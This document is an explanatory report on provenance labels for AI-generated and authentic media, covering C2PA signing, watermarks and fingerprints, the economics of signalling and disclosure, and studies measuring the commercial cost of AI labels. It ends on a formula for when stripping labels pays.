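# Will provenance labels for AI content survive market incentives to strip them?

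## What provenance labels say and who attaches them

A provenance label is any mark, record or notice of how a piece of content was made and what people or software later did to it. Examples include the words "AI-generated" under a video, the small "cr" pin on some LinkedIn photographs, and signals in an image's pixels that only software can detect. These labels have become a practical concern because people now often mistake AI-generated images, voices and videos for recordings.

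Most provenance labels are either AI marks, which attribute content wholly or in part to an AI system, or authenticity claims, which attribute it to a camera, a named source or a human maker. Someone who wants to pass off a generated picture as a photograph would like to remove the AI mark and add an authenticity claim, and many people who make, sell or host content have a weaker form of the same interest. Whether labels can stay informative under that pressure depends first on how they work and who can attach, keep or remove them.

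Much of the technology behind provenance labels comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which publishes an open technical standard of the same name. Records made under the standard are known publicly as Content Credentials. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the image-verification company Truepic founded the coalition in February 2021, according to C2PA's news archive. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined its steering committee in 2024, and TikTok followed in July 2026. IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, counts more than 400 other members of the coalition.

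### The kinds of label

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the picture or sound, such as the date, the camera model or a caption. Ordinary metadata proves very little, since anyone can rewrite it. Signed metadata carries a cryptographic signature that no longer matches if somebody changes the contents. C2PA's version is the manifest, a signed block of statements about a file's origin and edits. It can name the tool, the date, each editing step and the part of the picture that an AI tool changed. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of the main labelling methods, treats the manifest as the only sound basis for a high-confidence result, but also rates it as easy for an ordinary user to remove. A screenshot does not copy the manifest, and some social media sites discard it on upload.

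A watermark is embedded in the content itself, as slight changes to pixels or sound or as a pattern in word choice. People do not notice it, but a detector designed for the pattern can find it. Because it is part of the content, it often survives screenshots or resizing that destroy metadata. However, it can hold much less detail than metadata, sometimes only a tracking number, and detection is a matter of probability, unlike a signature check, which gives a yes or no. A positive result is evidence that a particular company's system produced or exported the content, but it does not identify who requested it or rule out later changes.

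Fingerprints add nothing to the file. Software computes a short code from a picture's broad visual features and stores it in a database. Anyone with access can later compute the code of a suspect copy and look for a near match. Microsoft's PhotoDNA finds known child-abuse images this way, and Google's Content ID finds copyrighted video. Nobody can strip a fingerprint, but the method finds only registered content, and two different pictures occasionally produce the same code. Young and colleagues therefore want a human to check each match, and they see fingerprints mainly as a tool for investigators.

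A visible mark is a logo or caption laid over an image, or an audible notice in a recording. Its only advantage is that people can recognize it without software. Anyone can crop it out or paste it onto a picture where it does not belong, so it proves very little on its own. AI companies increasingly let users decide whether to include one. OpenAI tells people to ask for a visible mark in the prompt if they want one. Android Authority reported that in August 2026 Google let Gemini users turn off the visible mark, while keeping the hidden watermark and C2PA metadata.

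Labels can also come from self-disclosure, in which the person who posts the content ticks a box or writes a line about how they made it. Such a label rests only on the poster's word, and if the poster says nothing, that is even weaker evidence that no AI was involved. India's draft rules of 2025 would have required large social platforms to ask uploaders for a declaration and then verify it by technical means. The drafters evidently did not expect declarations to be reliable on their own.

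### What a signature proves

Signing begins with a hash, a short string of characters that software computes from a file. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash, and in practice nobody can construct a second file with the same hash. According to C2PA (2025), a manifest has three parts: the assertions, which are statements about the file; the claim, which ties those statements to a signer; and the signature, which protects both from undetected changes. Every manifest must include two assertions. One lists actions such as "created" or "edited", and the other, called the hard binding, holds the hash that links the manifest to that exact file.

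The signature relies on a pair of mathematically linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature came from the matching private key without seeing that key.

A certificate is also needed to show whose key it is. In it, an organisation called a certificate authority vouches that a given public key belongs to a given signer. Web browsers use the same technology to confirm that a page comes from a bank. Anyone can issue certificates, so a checking tool also needs a trust list of issuers whose certificates it will accept. C2PA maintains its own list and runs a conformance programme, in which makers of cameras, AI generators and editing software submit evidence that their products follow the standard and protect their keys.

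A checking tool first looks for a signed manifest in the file. It then verifies the signature and traces the certificate to the trust list. Last, it recomputes the file's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. If every check passes, the reader knows who signed the manifest and that the file and the signed statements have not changed since.

The signer of a manifest is usually a product. IPTC explains that under the current rules, only hardware and software tools sign manifests. A newspaper that wants its own name on a picture adds a separate identity statement and signs that with a second certificate, which costs from a few hundred to a few thousand dollars or euros a year. IPTC keeps a list of verified news publishers for this purpose. To join the list, an applicant has to show that it publishes news, but IPTC does not judge its quality.

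A valid signature also does not show that the content is true. A staged event shot on a signing camera gets a valid record, and so does a real event that someone later posts with a false caption. C2PA warns in its explainer that provenance information cannot settle whether content is accurate. Even the record's statements about how the file was made are only as reliable as the signer, because a false statement can carry a valid signature. Young and colleagues put most trust in files that a company generates and signs inside its own data centre, and much less in those signed on a personal computer, whose owner can tamper with the signing program and feed it any statements they like. C2PA certificates now record a security level for this reason, though the public is unlikely to know what the levels mean.

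### An AI image on its way to a reader

When someone asks ChatGPT for a picture of a flooded street, OpenAI's system generates the image and attaches a signed manifest that identifies OpenAI as the issuer. It also embeds SynthID, a watermark that Google DeepMind developed and OpenAI adopted for images in May 2026 (OpenAI, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). Only the generator's operator can mark an image as it is created. Someone who runs an open-source model on their own machine is the operator, and can leave the marks out.

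Next the user opens the picture in an editor. Software that supports C2PA, such as Photoshop, can list the original as an "ingredient", keep its history, record the new edits and sign again. An editor without C2PA support may save a file with no manifest, or with one whose hash no longer matches. If the user takes a screenshot instead, the manifest is lost, but the watermark may well remain.

Once a file is uploaded, the platform controls its provenance label. TikTok reads the manifest and labels the post as AI-generated without asking the uploader. LinkedIn shows a "cr" pin that readers can click to see the tool and the certificate's owner. But LinkedIn also strips the manifest from the copy it displays, so a reader who saves the picture cannot check it with a verification tool. Other sites drop the metadata and show no label. Stripping, meaning any removal of a label, is often a by-product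 of how a site processes files.

Whether readers see a label depends on the platform, unless they check the file themselves. Browsers do not display Content Credentials by default, though a plug-in can. Readers can also upload the file to OpenAI's public checking page or ask Google's Gemini app, where people had used the equivalent check 50 million times by May 2026, according to IT Brief New Zealand. OpenAI's tool checks for the manifest and the watermark separately, and one can be present without the other. The sample response in OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, shows a trusted manifest and no detectable watermark. If the tool finds neither, the result is inconclusive. The picture may have lost its marks, been made before they were introduced, or come from another company's generator or a camera.

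### How a watermark leads back to a lost manifest

A watermark can also help recover a manifest that a platform has removed. The company that signs the image stores a copy of the manifest in an online database under an identification number and hides that number in the pixels. A checking tool reads the number, fetches the copy and compares the hash in it with the hash of the file at hand. C2PA calls this link between the image and the stored manifest a soft binding. A fingerprint can also provide the link, using a code computed from the picture to look up the manifest.

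Comparing the hashes matters more than recovering the manifest. If the platform removed the manifest but left the picture unchanged, the hashes match and the result is as strong as if the manifest had never been removed. If the platform also shrank or recompressed the picture, the hashes differ. The tool can then report only that the picture seems to derive from a registered one, and cannot distinguish a harmless resize from a swapped face. Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results that a check of manifest, watermark and fingerprint might return. Only 20 gave high confidence, and all of those depended on a matching hash. They recommend that checking tools not show the public the weaker results, or at least set them clearly apart.

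Someone also has to pay for the database that recovery depends on and keep it running. The watermark has to stay partly secret, because anyone who knows exactly how it works can remove it. Adobe has published the specification for the TrustMark watermark, so according to IPTC, TrustMark protects against accidental loss of metadata but not against someone determined to remove it.

### A photograph on its way to a reader

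The camera app on Google's Pixel 10 phone signs every JPEG photo with a key that a security chip generates and holds. Before that, Google, acting as certificate authority, checks that the phone is genuine, that it started up with unmodified software and that the request comes from the real camera app, and only then issues a certificate (Lynch and Hanna, 2025, *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*). Each key signs a single photo, so nobody can link two pictures to the same owner by comparing keys. A protected clock in the phone adds a trusted time-stamp, even offline, so the record stays valid after the certificate expires.

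Leica, Nikon, Canon and Sony also sell cameras that can sign photos, mostly expensive models for professionals. Apple is preparing its own system, which apparently does not use C2PA, according to Cult of Mac. Even a genuine photo taken with any other device has no signed record from the moment of capture.

An accurate record of an edit can still mislead. Young and colleagues describe someone who uses an AI "erase" tool on a trivial detail in a real photograph. The tool correctly signs a statement that AI modified the image. If a website shortens this to "AI", the label is accurate but discredits a genuine photograph. They propose showing readers a thumbnail of the original and the region that changed, which requires the platform to keep those details and make room to display them.

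News organisations often remove the camera's record because it may contain the place and exact time of capture, which can endanger a source or photographer. IPTC therefore recommends "clean slate stamping", in which the newsroom wipes all existing C2PA metadata at publication and attaches a new manifest with only the statements it is willing to vouch for. Readers then rely on the newsroom's statements and can't check the camera's signature directly. This is a sensible practice, so a missing camera record is not a sign of bad faith.

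After publication, the photograph faces the same risks as the AI image. The first is the publisher's own website software, which may strip metadata unless someone configures it not to. If the manifest survives, services display it differently. Google Photos summarizes the edits and any use of AI in a section called "How this was made", which takes three taps to reach, according to Google's help page. YouTube can show that a video was "created with a camera".

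### Hard to remove, hard to forge

The two routes use much of the same technology but have to withstand opposite attacks. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) explains that a traditional watermark certifies authenticity and should be hard to forge, while an AI watermark should be hard to remove. An AI watermark should stay readable even after considerable alteration, whereas a digital signature should break when someone alters the document.

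People usually want to keep an authenticity claim on their content, whereas they often want to remove an AI mark. The main threat to authenticity claims is therefore forgery by outsiders. A signed manifest suits these claims well because stealing a signer's credentials is much harder than deleting a block of data. It works poorly as the only AI mark because C2PA metadata is removable by design and the person holding the file may want to remove it, which is why AI companies add watermarks. These incentives are sometimes reversed. For example, a politician caught on a genuine recording would benefit from an AI mark on it.

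Removal is also hard to punish, because so much honest content has no label either. If only AI content carries labels, people tend to assume that anything unlabelled is real, a mistake that Lynch and Hanna call the implied truth effect. Google's answer is to sort media by whether they come with verifiable proof of how they were made, whatever the method. Susser and colleagues point out that a missing record would count against a picture only if honest photographers and publishers attached records to nearly everything. IPTC hopes that a missing record will one day be enough to warn viewers, but C2PA's explainer gives only "Maybe" as the answer to whether people should distrust media without credentials. For now, an unlabelled picture of a flooded street could be a generated image that lost its label on upload, or a real photo taken by a resident whose phone doesn't attach provenance records.

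## When a label carries information

The person who posts a picture of a flooded street usually knows whether it came from a camera or an image generator, but the reader usually doesn't. Economists have studied trade under this kind of imbalance since 1970. Their results explain when a label can correct the imbalance, and why it can't do so if anyone can add or drop it freely.

### Markets where buyers cannot see quality

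Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars as an example. An owner learns by driving whether a car is good or a "lemon", but a buyer cannot tell by looking it over. Good and bad cars therefore sell for the same price, which reflects the average car for sale. Owners of good cars find that price too low, so they don't sell. Average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and owners of middling cars stop selling too. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), which gave Akerlof a share of that year's economics prize, called the article probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information.

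In Akerlof's example, the market disappears. Car quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2. A seller values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should be sold. But at a price p of 2 or less, only owners whose cars have quality p or lower will sell. The average car on offer then has quality p/2, which makes it worth only three quarters of p to a buyer. A price above 2 attracts no better cars, so nobody buys at any price. Akerlof counted the lost trade as a cost of dishonesty, in addition to the losses of cheated buyers.

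The argument requires that sellers know the quality and buyers can't see it, and online content fits both premises well. In some ways the reader is worse off than the car buyer, who soon discovers the car's quality, because the reader may never learn how a work was made. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (McGurk and Khachaturov, 2026) calls human authorship a credence attribute, meaning one that buyers cannot reliably determine from the finished work.

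Akerlof's model also requires buyers to suspect that some goods are lemons and lower their offers accordingly. Readers sometimes respond to content in the same way. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues showed people identical human-written Airbnb profiles and attributed some to AI. The attribution lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. If readers assume everything in a feed is genuine, they don't discount the good content, and they value the fakes just as highly.

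The remaining premise, that owners of good things can withdraw them, is only partly true here. A professional who sells stock photographs may stop selling them if buyers stop paying for real ones. A resident who films a flood for the neighbours will still post the video, because they aren't selling it. Akerlof's spiral therefore describes markets for prints, illustrations and news photographs better than it describes social media in general.

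"Human" and "AI" also may not correspond to "good" and "bad". *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) objects that people often create with AI tools, so knowing that a model produced an output does not settle who its author is. It also objects that readers wrongly take an AI label to mean the content is inaccurate. Both objections are right, and they limit the theory to cases where somebody values the origin itself, such as a collector who wants a person's handiwork or an editor who needs a record of an event.

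Akerlof listed several institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, licences and brand names. A brand lets buyers retaliate, because they can stop buying from a company that disappoints them. Buyers have no similar way to punish an anonymous account that has no history and no future plans.

### What makes a signal believable

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, studied job applicants, who are in much the same position as that account because they enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. Any applicant can claim to be a good worker, so Spence asked what an employer could observe that would separate true claims from false ones.

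Spence divided observable characteristics into indices, which a person cannot change, and signals, which a person can change by spending money, time or effort. Education is a signal. He argued that it can distinguish good workers from bad ones only if good workers need to spend less to get it. If everyone has to spend the same amount, everyone makes the same choice, and the employer learns nothing from it.

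His example has two groups of workers, worth 1 and 2 to an employer. An amount y of education costs the less productive group y and the more productive group y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers skip education if 1 > 2 − y*, and more productive workers get it if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2. The employer then finds that educated workers are more productive and has no reason to change the pay scale, even though education in this example teaches them nothing useful. Economists call this a separating equilibrium.

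Spence also found stable states in which the diploma conveys no information. If the requirement is easy enough to meet and employers take a missing diploma as proof of low ability, everyone gets the diploma and it becomes a mere prerequisite. A state in which the two groups look alike is called a pooling equilibrium. The same market can settle into either kind of state, depending on what employers believed at the start.

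In Spence's model, employers see how workers perform after hiring and correct any mistaken beliefs about education. This premise fits online content poorly, because a reader who trusts a false label often never learns that it was false. Spence defined equilibrium as a state in which new evidence doesn't contradict people's beliefs. When readers get little evidence, they can keep trusting a worthless label, or ignoring a sound one, for a long time.

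### A certificate for a print

For a label that a seller either has or lacks, Spence's two conditions reduce to a single line. Call the extra amount that buyers pay for labelled work the premium. An honest maker gets the label if it costs less than the premium. Someone whose claim would be false stays away if the label costs more than the premium. The label separates them when

**honest maker's cost < premium < cost of a false claim.**

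Suppose a print sells for $30 if buyers believe a person made it and $20 if they believe AI made it. A certificate that a person made the print costs an honest artist $2, while a false one costs the seller of an AI print $15. The artist earns $28 with the certificate and $20 without it. The seller of the AI print would earn only $15 with a false certificate, so they sell without one for $20. Only human-made prints carry the certificate, so buyers are right to pay extra for it.

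| What a false certificate costs | AI seller's take with it | AI seller's take without it | Does the label separate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $15 | $20 | Yes |
| $6 | $24 | $20 | No |
| $6, plus a 5% chance of a $200 penalty | $14 on average | $20 | Yes |

If the price of a false certificate drops to $6, the AI seller gains $4 by cheating, and buyers who notice will stop paying the full premium. A 5% chance of a $200 penalty adds $10 to the expected cost of cheating, bringing it to $16 and restoring the separation. A $200 penalty would be enough with any chance of detection above 2%, as would any penalty above $80 with a 5% chance.

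A money-back guarantee, the first remedy on Akerlof's list, is much less effective here. Refunding $30 to one buyer in twenty costs the cheat an average of $1.50 per print. Adding the $6 brings the total to $7.50, which is still below the premium. Guarantees work for cars because owners notice when a bad car breaks down. Few buyers would notice that a print was falsely certified, so the penalty for the cheats who get caught has to be several times the price.

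These are costs per print, and forgers can often spread theirs over many prints. A seller who spends $1,500 on a way to fake certificates and uses it on 1,000 prints pays $1.50 for each, less than the honest artist does. A single $200 fine spread over 1,000 prints comes to 20 cents each. Because forgers can spread their costs, the effort of the first forgery is a poor measure of a label's strength. This matters more for digital files, which people can produce and post by the thousand.

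The condition can also fail for the honest maker. Spence pointed out that a favourable difference in costs is necessary but not sufficient. A certificate that cost the artist $12 and a forger $40 would be very hard to abuse, but nobody would buy it. A news publisher's signing certificate may well not be worth buying for a small local paper whose readers pay nothing extra for signed pictures.

### When silence counts as bad news

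Two papers from 1981 instead examine what a buyer should conclude when a seller withholds information they could disclose. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may stay silent or be vague, but may not lie.

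A seller who states that a box holds "at least six" apples must have exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed seven. A seller with three would likewise gain by stating "at least three". Each seller with more apples than the worst remaining case has a reason to speak up, until only the seller with no apples gains nothing by it. A buyer who hears nothing therefore concludes that the box is empty. Grossman showed that this result holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the same customer again.

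Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who may conceal any of his data but may not misreport it. When the buyer sees that something is missing, he assumes the worst about it, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. This would be an excellent outcome for images, because everyone with a genuine photograph would attach its record and readers would rightly treat a picture without one as fake.

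The conclusion depends on strong assumptions, few of which hold for online content. One is that sellers cannot lie, or that buyers find out afterwards if they do. A signed manifest only partly ensures this, because a signer can still sign a false statement.

Disclosure must also be free. Grossman warned that his theorem fails when disclosure is costly. Suppose that nine prints in ten are human-made and that no seller certifies. Buyers will pay $29 for any print, the average of what the mixture is worth to them. An artist who certifies gets $30 but pays $2 for the certificate, and ends up a dollar worse off. So nobody certifies, and a missing certificate doesn't suggest that a print is AI-made. Once AI prints exceed a fifth of the total, the average falls below $28 and artists earn more by certifying. But if buyers in the original market expected certificates and paid only $20 for a print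 without one, every artist would certify and earn $28. That outcome is also stable, and it leaves artists a dollar poorer than if there were no certificates. Spence found that education can likewise become a requirement that even the better workers would prefer to abolish.

The premise that buyers know what the seller could have disclosed fits online content worst. Milgrom acknowledged that he had assumed an extreme form of it, in which the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested that a more realistic model would let the amount of data vary in a way the buyer can't check. Online readers are in roughly that position, since they can't tell whether the sender of an unlabelled picture ever had a manifest to show.

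Susser and colleagues argue that a missing record means little until nearly all honest makers attach one. For example, if half of 100 prints are human-made and a tenth of those carry certificates, 45 of the 95 uncertified prints are human-made, so a buyer learns almost nothing from a missing certificate. If nine tenths carry them, only 5 of the 55 uncertified prints are human-made, and suspicion is reasonable. A photography competition that required the original camera file from every finalist would come much closer to Milgrom's assumptions, since any real photographer could supply one and a refusal would be hard to explain innocently.

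Readers must also treat a missing label as a reason for doubt, and in at least one experiment they tended to do the opposite. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study in which labels on AI-generated images made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with those images, but more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made pictures. They seem to have taken the missing label as reassurance, which resembles the implied truth effect Lynch and Hanna warned about.

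One variation in Milgrom's paper fits small screens better than his main result does. If the buyer can take in only a few pieces of data, the salesman reports the most favourable ones. Similarly, a platform with room for one badge might display "captured with a camera" and put the list of edits in a menu. The badge would be accurate, but it would leave out the edits, which matter more to the reader.

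### Human-made labels and the cost of lying

McGurk and Khachaturov apply Spence's model to labels for human-made work. They expect AI to make standard cognitive work so cheap that buyers will pay a premium for verified human involvement, and they ask when a label could sustain that premium. Their condition is the one derived above: the cost of a false claim, including damage to reputation and legal liability, must exceed the premium, and the premium must exceed a human producer's cost of documenting the work.

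They also describe how the condition could become harder to meet. As AI output becomes more abundant and competent, they expect the premium for human work to rise, while better imitation lowers the cost of a false claim. In the print market, a premium of $16 would make even the $15 forgery worth buying. So the more buyers value a human-made label, the more it must cost to fake if it is to remain informative. The size of the premium is still uncertain. McGurk and Khachaturov see solid evidence that human-origin labels increase what buyers will pay only in limited areas, such as handmade goods and art.

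Their most ambitious claim is that human-made labels have an advantage over the ordinary signals Spence described. They argue that an AI-made product cannot acquire the label without contradicting it, so the difference in costs is "partially guaranteed by the logical structure of the provenance claim."

As stated, this conflates being human-made with being labeled human-made. A human-made label on an AI print is necessarily false, but that does not make the label expensive to obtain. Akerlof's used-car market fails even though a lemon cannot truthfully be called a good car. The two penalties McGurk and Khachaturov name for a false claim, lost reputation and liability, arise only if somebody finds out, and they say buyers cannot reliably detect AI authorship from the work itself. Where nobody else can check the claim either, the chance of a penalty is zero, and the seller's only cost is that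 of obtaining the label.

Typing a caption such as "made by hand" takes no effort for honest or dishonest sellers. *Unspectacular Feed* classes self-declared AI labels as conventional signals, which depend on other people to enforce them, unlike signals that are reliable because they are hard to fake. A self-declared human-made label is also a conventional signal. Because it is equally easy for everyone to use, Spence's result applies and the label cannot separate honest sellers from dishonest ones. Where a certifier wants sketches and drafts as evidence, the honest maker may even have to do more work than the dishonest one, since keeping a record of weeks of work is tedious and an AI system can produce plausible drafts in minutes.

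In Spence's model, a less able worker who struggles through a degree commits no fraud, because the worker really has the degree. But a seller who labels an AI print as human-made has made a false statement, which a court, a platform or a customer can punish if the lie is detected. Some people also dislike lying, which is a psychic cost of the kind Spence counted, but the most worrying sellers presumably feel it least.

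McGurk and Khachaturov partly concede the point, writing that the separation lasts only if verification technology keeps pace with imitation. They answer the objection that authenticity can be simulated by saying that buyers at first rely on knowing the maker personally, and that certification bodies and trusted brokers emerge once this is no longer enough to rule out imitations. This is a reasonable forecast of demand for verification, but demand doesn't guarantee a method that works, and the bodies that sell verification may have their own reasons to be lenient.

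Authenticity claims about photographs are in a better position because there is something to check besides the picture. A Pixel 10 owner gets a signed record with no extra effort, while a forger has to defeat or bypass the phone's safeguards. This is the kind of difference in effort that Spence required. However, the record only establishes what a device did. McGurk and Khachaturov acknowledge that Content Credentials alone cannot establish whether a person's judgment or attention was an essential part of the work.

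### Why an AI mark needs outside support

In Spence's model, workers pay for education because employers reward it. An AI mark does not fit this model because sellers gain by removing it. The seller of an AI print gets $20 with the mark and up to $30 without it, so the seller has a reason to remove the mark even if attaching it is free. The exception is a market in which buyers already assume that any print is AI-made unless proven otherwise. The mark does not lower the price there, but it also does not change what buyers believe.

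The separating condition still applies when the missing mark is the signal. Human makers get an unmarked print for free, while AI sellers must pay to remove the mark and risk a penalty for hiding the origin. An unmarked print is good evidence of human making only if the removal cost plus the expected penalty exceeds the premium. Sellers whose generators never add a mark face only the expected penalty.

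Spence's other category, the index, is a better fit. An index is an observable fact that its bearer cannot change, and AI origin would be one if nobody could remove a watermark. Spence remarked in a footnote that a characteristic people could alter can still work as an index if altering it costs more than they would gain. A removable watermark could therefore still be reliable on a $10 print, though perhaps not on a forged video that could swing an election. *AI and the Market for Signals* (2026), which analyses policies towards AI-produced work, treats perfect authentication as an upper bound on what real tools deliver. It cites a proof that, under certain assumptions, an attacker with limited resources can strip any strong watermark without spoiling the content. It also finds that even a perfect watermark might leave people better or worse off, depending on the market.

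When a label depends on posters declaring their own AI use, the threat of punishment has to enforce it in place of technology. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models a platform whose creators can work without AI, use it and disclose it, or use it and hide it. Viewers value content less when it has an AI label. A creator who hides AI use gets full value if the platform's detector misses it. If the detector catches it, the creator gets the usual AI discount, loses further trust and receives a penalty.

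Wu and colleagues assume in their charts that the detector is right 60% of the time and that a creator caught hiding AI use keeps 80% of what openly labelled work would have earned. If AI content is as good as human work and there is no penalty, disclosure pays only for creators whose audiences still give labelled work at least 77% of its full value. A penalty worth a fifth of the post's full value lowers that threshold to 54%, and a penalty of two thirds removes any reason to hide AI use. Creators disclose only because of the risk of being caught and the losses that would follow.

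As AI content improves, creators can earn more by hiding its origin, so a fixed penalty deters fewer of them. The platform in the model, which takes a share of creators' revenue, sets a penalty high enough to deter all concealment when AI content is mediocre. As quality improves, the platform accepts some concealment to keep good content coming, and eventually it sets the penalty to zero.

Wu and colleagues assume that viewers give undetected AI content its full value, however much of it there is. Akerlof would instead have expected viewers to become suspicious of unlabelled posts in general. That suspicion would reduce the reward for hiding AI use, but it would also lead viewers to mark down unlabelled work made without AI.

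## What an AI label costs the person who posts the content

In Wu and colleagues' model, creators weigh what they would lose from an AI label when deciding whether to hide their AI use. Researchers have measured these losses for adverts, crowdfunding projects, games, stories, paintings and news, with estimates ranging from zero to nearly half of sales. Data from real markets mostly show larger losses than surveys and online experiments do.

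### Clicks, pledges and sales

Researchers at New York University and Emory University ran banner adverts on Google's display network, some designed by humans and some generated by AI. The AI adverts had a click rate up to 19% higher than the human ones, according to NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox*. AI adverts labelled as such had a click rate about 31.5% lower than unlabelled human adverts, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*. If both figures apply to the same adverts, an AI advert gets up to 119 clicks without the label and about 69 with it for every 100 clicks on a human advert.

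In *AI in disguise*, Exner, Hartmann and colleagues studied how adverts look, using data on more than 16 billion views of adverts from over 7,000 advertisers. AI-generated images attracted more clicks than human-made ones, but only when they did not look AI-generated. Viewers seem to respond less well to images they think are AI-generated, so advertisers gain most from using AI when viewers don't notice it.

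TV Technology's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance* describes an industry study that found no such penalty. The research firm MediaScience showed video adverts to 900 Americans, with one of four AI labels or none. Text labels made viewers more aware that AI had made the advert, but no label significantly changed which brand they chose or how much they liked the advert. If the viewers were split evenly, each group had only about 180 people, too few to reliably detect a modest drop. MediaScience also developed an AI video platform that collaborated on the study, so it has an interest in the result.

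Losses are larger where people commit money. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter announced in *Introducing Our AI Policy* that from 29 August 2023 creators would have to specify how their projects use AI. In *How to Disclose?*, Wang and Liang (2026) compared AI projects with all others before and after that date. They estimate that the rule cut the money AI projects raised by 39.8% and the number of backers by 23.9%, which implies that the average pledge also fell by about a fifth. But they identified AI projects by keyword, so the comparison group probably includes projects whose creators used AI without mentioning it. If backers turned against AI at about the same time, the estimates would include that effect too.

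Projects that relied more heavily on AI lost more. The loss was smaller when the creator's disclosure explained the AI use in detail and sounded sincere. A very upbeat tone increased the loss, apparently because it made backers suspect the creator was overselling the AI.

Video games show a similar pattern, though the evidence is weaker. The analyst Ross Burton examined 9,879 games released on Steam between January and October 2025, according to PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam*. After he adjusted for publisher, developer experience and type of game, those that disclosed AI use had about 53% fewer reviews. Burton calculated that a hidden factor could explain this only if it nearly tripled the odds of using AI and also cut reviews by 22%, though a small art budget might well do both.

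In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 152,634 shoppers on an Asian car-sales site to test labels on short summaries of customer reviews. Two groups of about 22,000 people saw summaries of each car's strengths and weaknesses. One group's summaries were labeled "AI-Generated". That group made more dealer appointments than the other group (2,164 against 1,752) but bought fewer cars (38 against 70).

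The researchers think shoppers took the label as a sign that software had read a great many reviews, which made the strengths more convincing but also made the weaknesses harder to ignore for someone about to spend some $62,000. When the summary listed only strengths, the label made almost no difference to purchases (87 against 85). So a seller can have a reason to remove a label even when it makes the text more believable.

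### Ratings, trust and belief

Experiments can isolate the effect of a label by showing everyone the same work. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans did this with creative writing by ChatGPT in 16 experiments with about 27,000 people. Readers who learned of the AI involvement rated the writing 6.2% lower on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Describing the work as a collaboration between a person and AI did not reliably reduce the penalty. The experiments ended in June 2024, and attitudes may have changed since.

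AI judges may penalise AI-labelled writing more than human judges do. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) describes an experiment in which 556 people and 13 AI models judged passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and GPT-4 versions of them. The people favoured passages labelled as human by 13.7 percentage points, and the AI models favoured them by 34.3 points. A writer whose work passes through an AI screening system could therefore lose more from an AI label than one whose readers are all human.

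*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites a study in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower for beauty, novelty and meaning when the label attributed them to AI. It is less clear whether buyers would pay less. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports that people tend to credit pictures they like to human artists, regardless of who made them, but the study included no purchases. If that tendency holds when people shop for art, the maker of an appealing AI picture would only have to leave off the label for viewers to assume a human made it.

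In news, readers' own suspicions may matter more than the label. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (2025), Adena, Alabrese and colleagues showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news-agency photograph or a closely matched AI image. Some also saw a photo credit or an AI label. In every group, between 36.5% and 39.3% then signed up for the publisher's newsletter, so neither the image nor the label made a measurable difference.

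However, 47% of those who saw the real photograph without a credit said it was AI-generated. People who thought their image was AI were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign up, even when it was real. This doesn't prove the suspicion put them off, because people who already distrusted the publisher may have been quicker to suspect AI, and the researchers asked about the image only after the sign-up decision. If suspicion is the cause, news photographers already bear part of the AI penalty, and others who remove an AI mark avoid only part of it.

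AI labels seem to have little effect on whether a text persuades. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. The messages were about equally persuasive whether they were labelled as the work of an AI model, labelled as the work of a human expert, or not labelled. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a representative sample of British adults thought an article was less accurate when it was labelled, but the label had few other effects. On this evidence, someone who posts text to change minds has less to gain from removing an AI label than someone who posts to sell.

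### Reach and pay on platforms

A label would hurt creators more if platforms showed labelled posts to fewer people or paid less for them. Platforms' published policies mostly present labels as information for viewers. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) lists ten platforms that describe their AI labels, and quotes a support page where TikTok says the labels let viewers know when a creator has used AI. Platforms threaten some creators with reduced visibility or removal, but Wu and colleagues describe these as penalties for hiding AI use. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, bans AI-generated posts, so anyone who labelled one there would be admitting to breaking the rules.

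Even without a rule against them, labelled posts could still reach fewer people if a platform promotes posts that attract clicks and viewers click less on labelled ones. The size of this effect is unknown. According to *AI Disclosure Labels Don't Hurt Ad Performance*, an article on the blog of the vendor Rewarx, Meta found that labelled adverts performed within 2% of unlabelled ones, but that figure is unproven.

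### When stripping pays

For a creator who cares only about money, these losses are the gain from removing the label. Stripping pays when

**gain > cost of removal + chance of being caught × penalty.**

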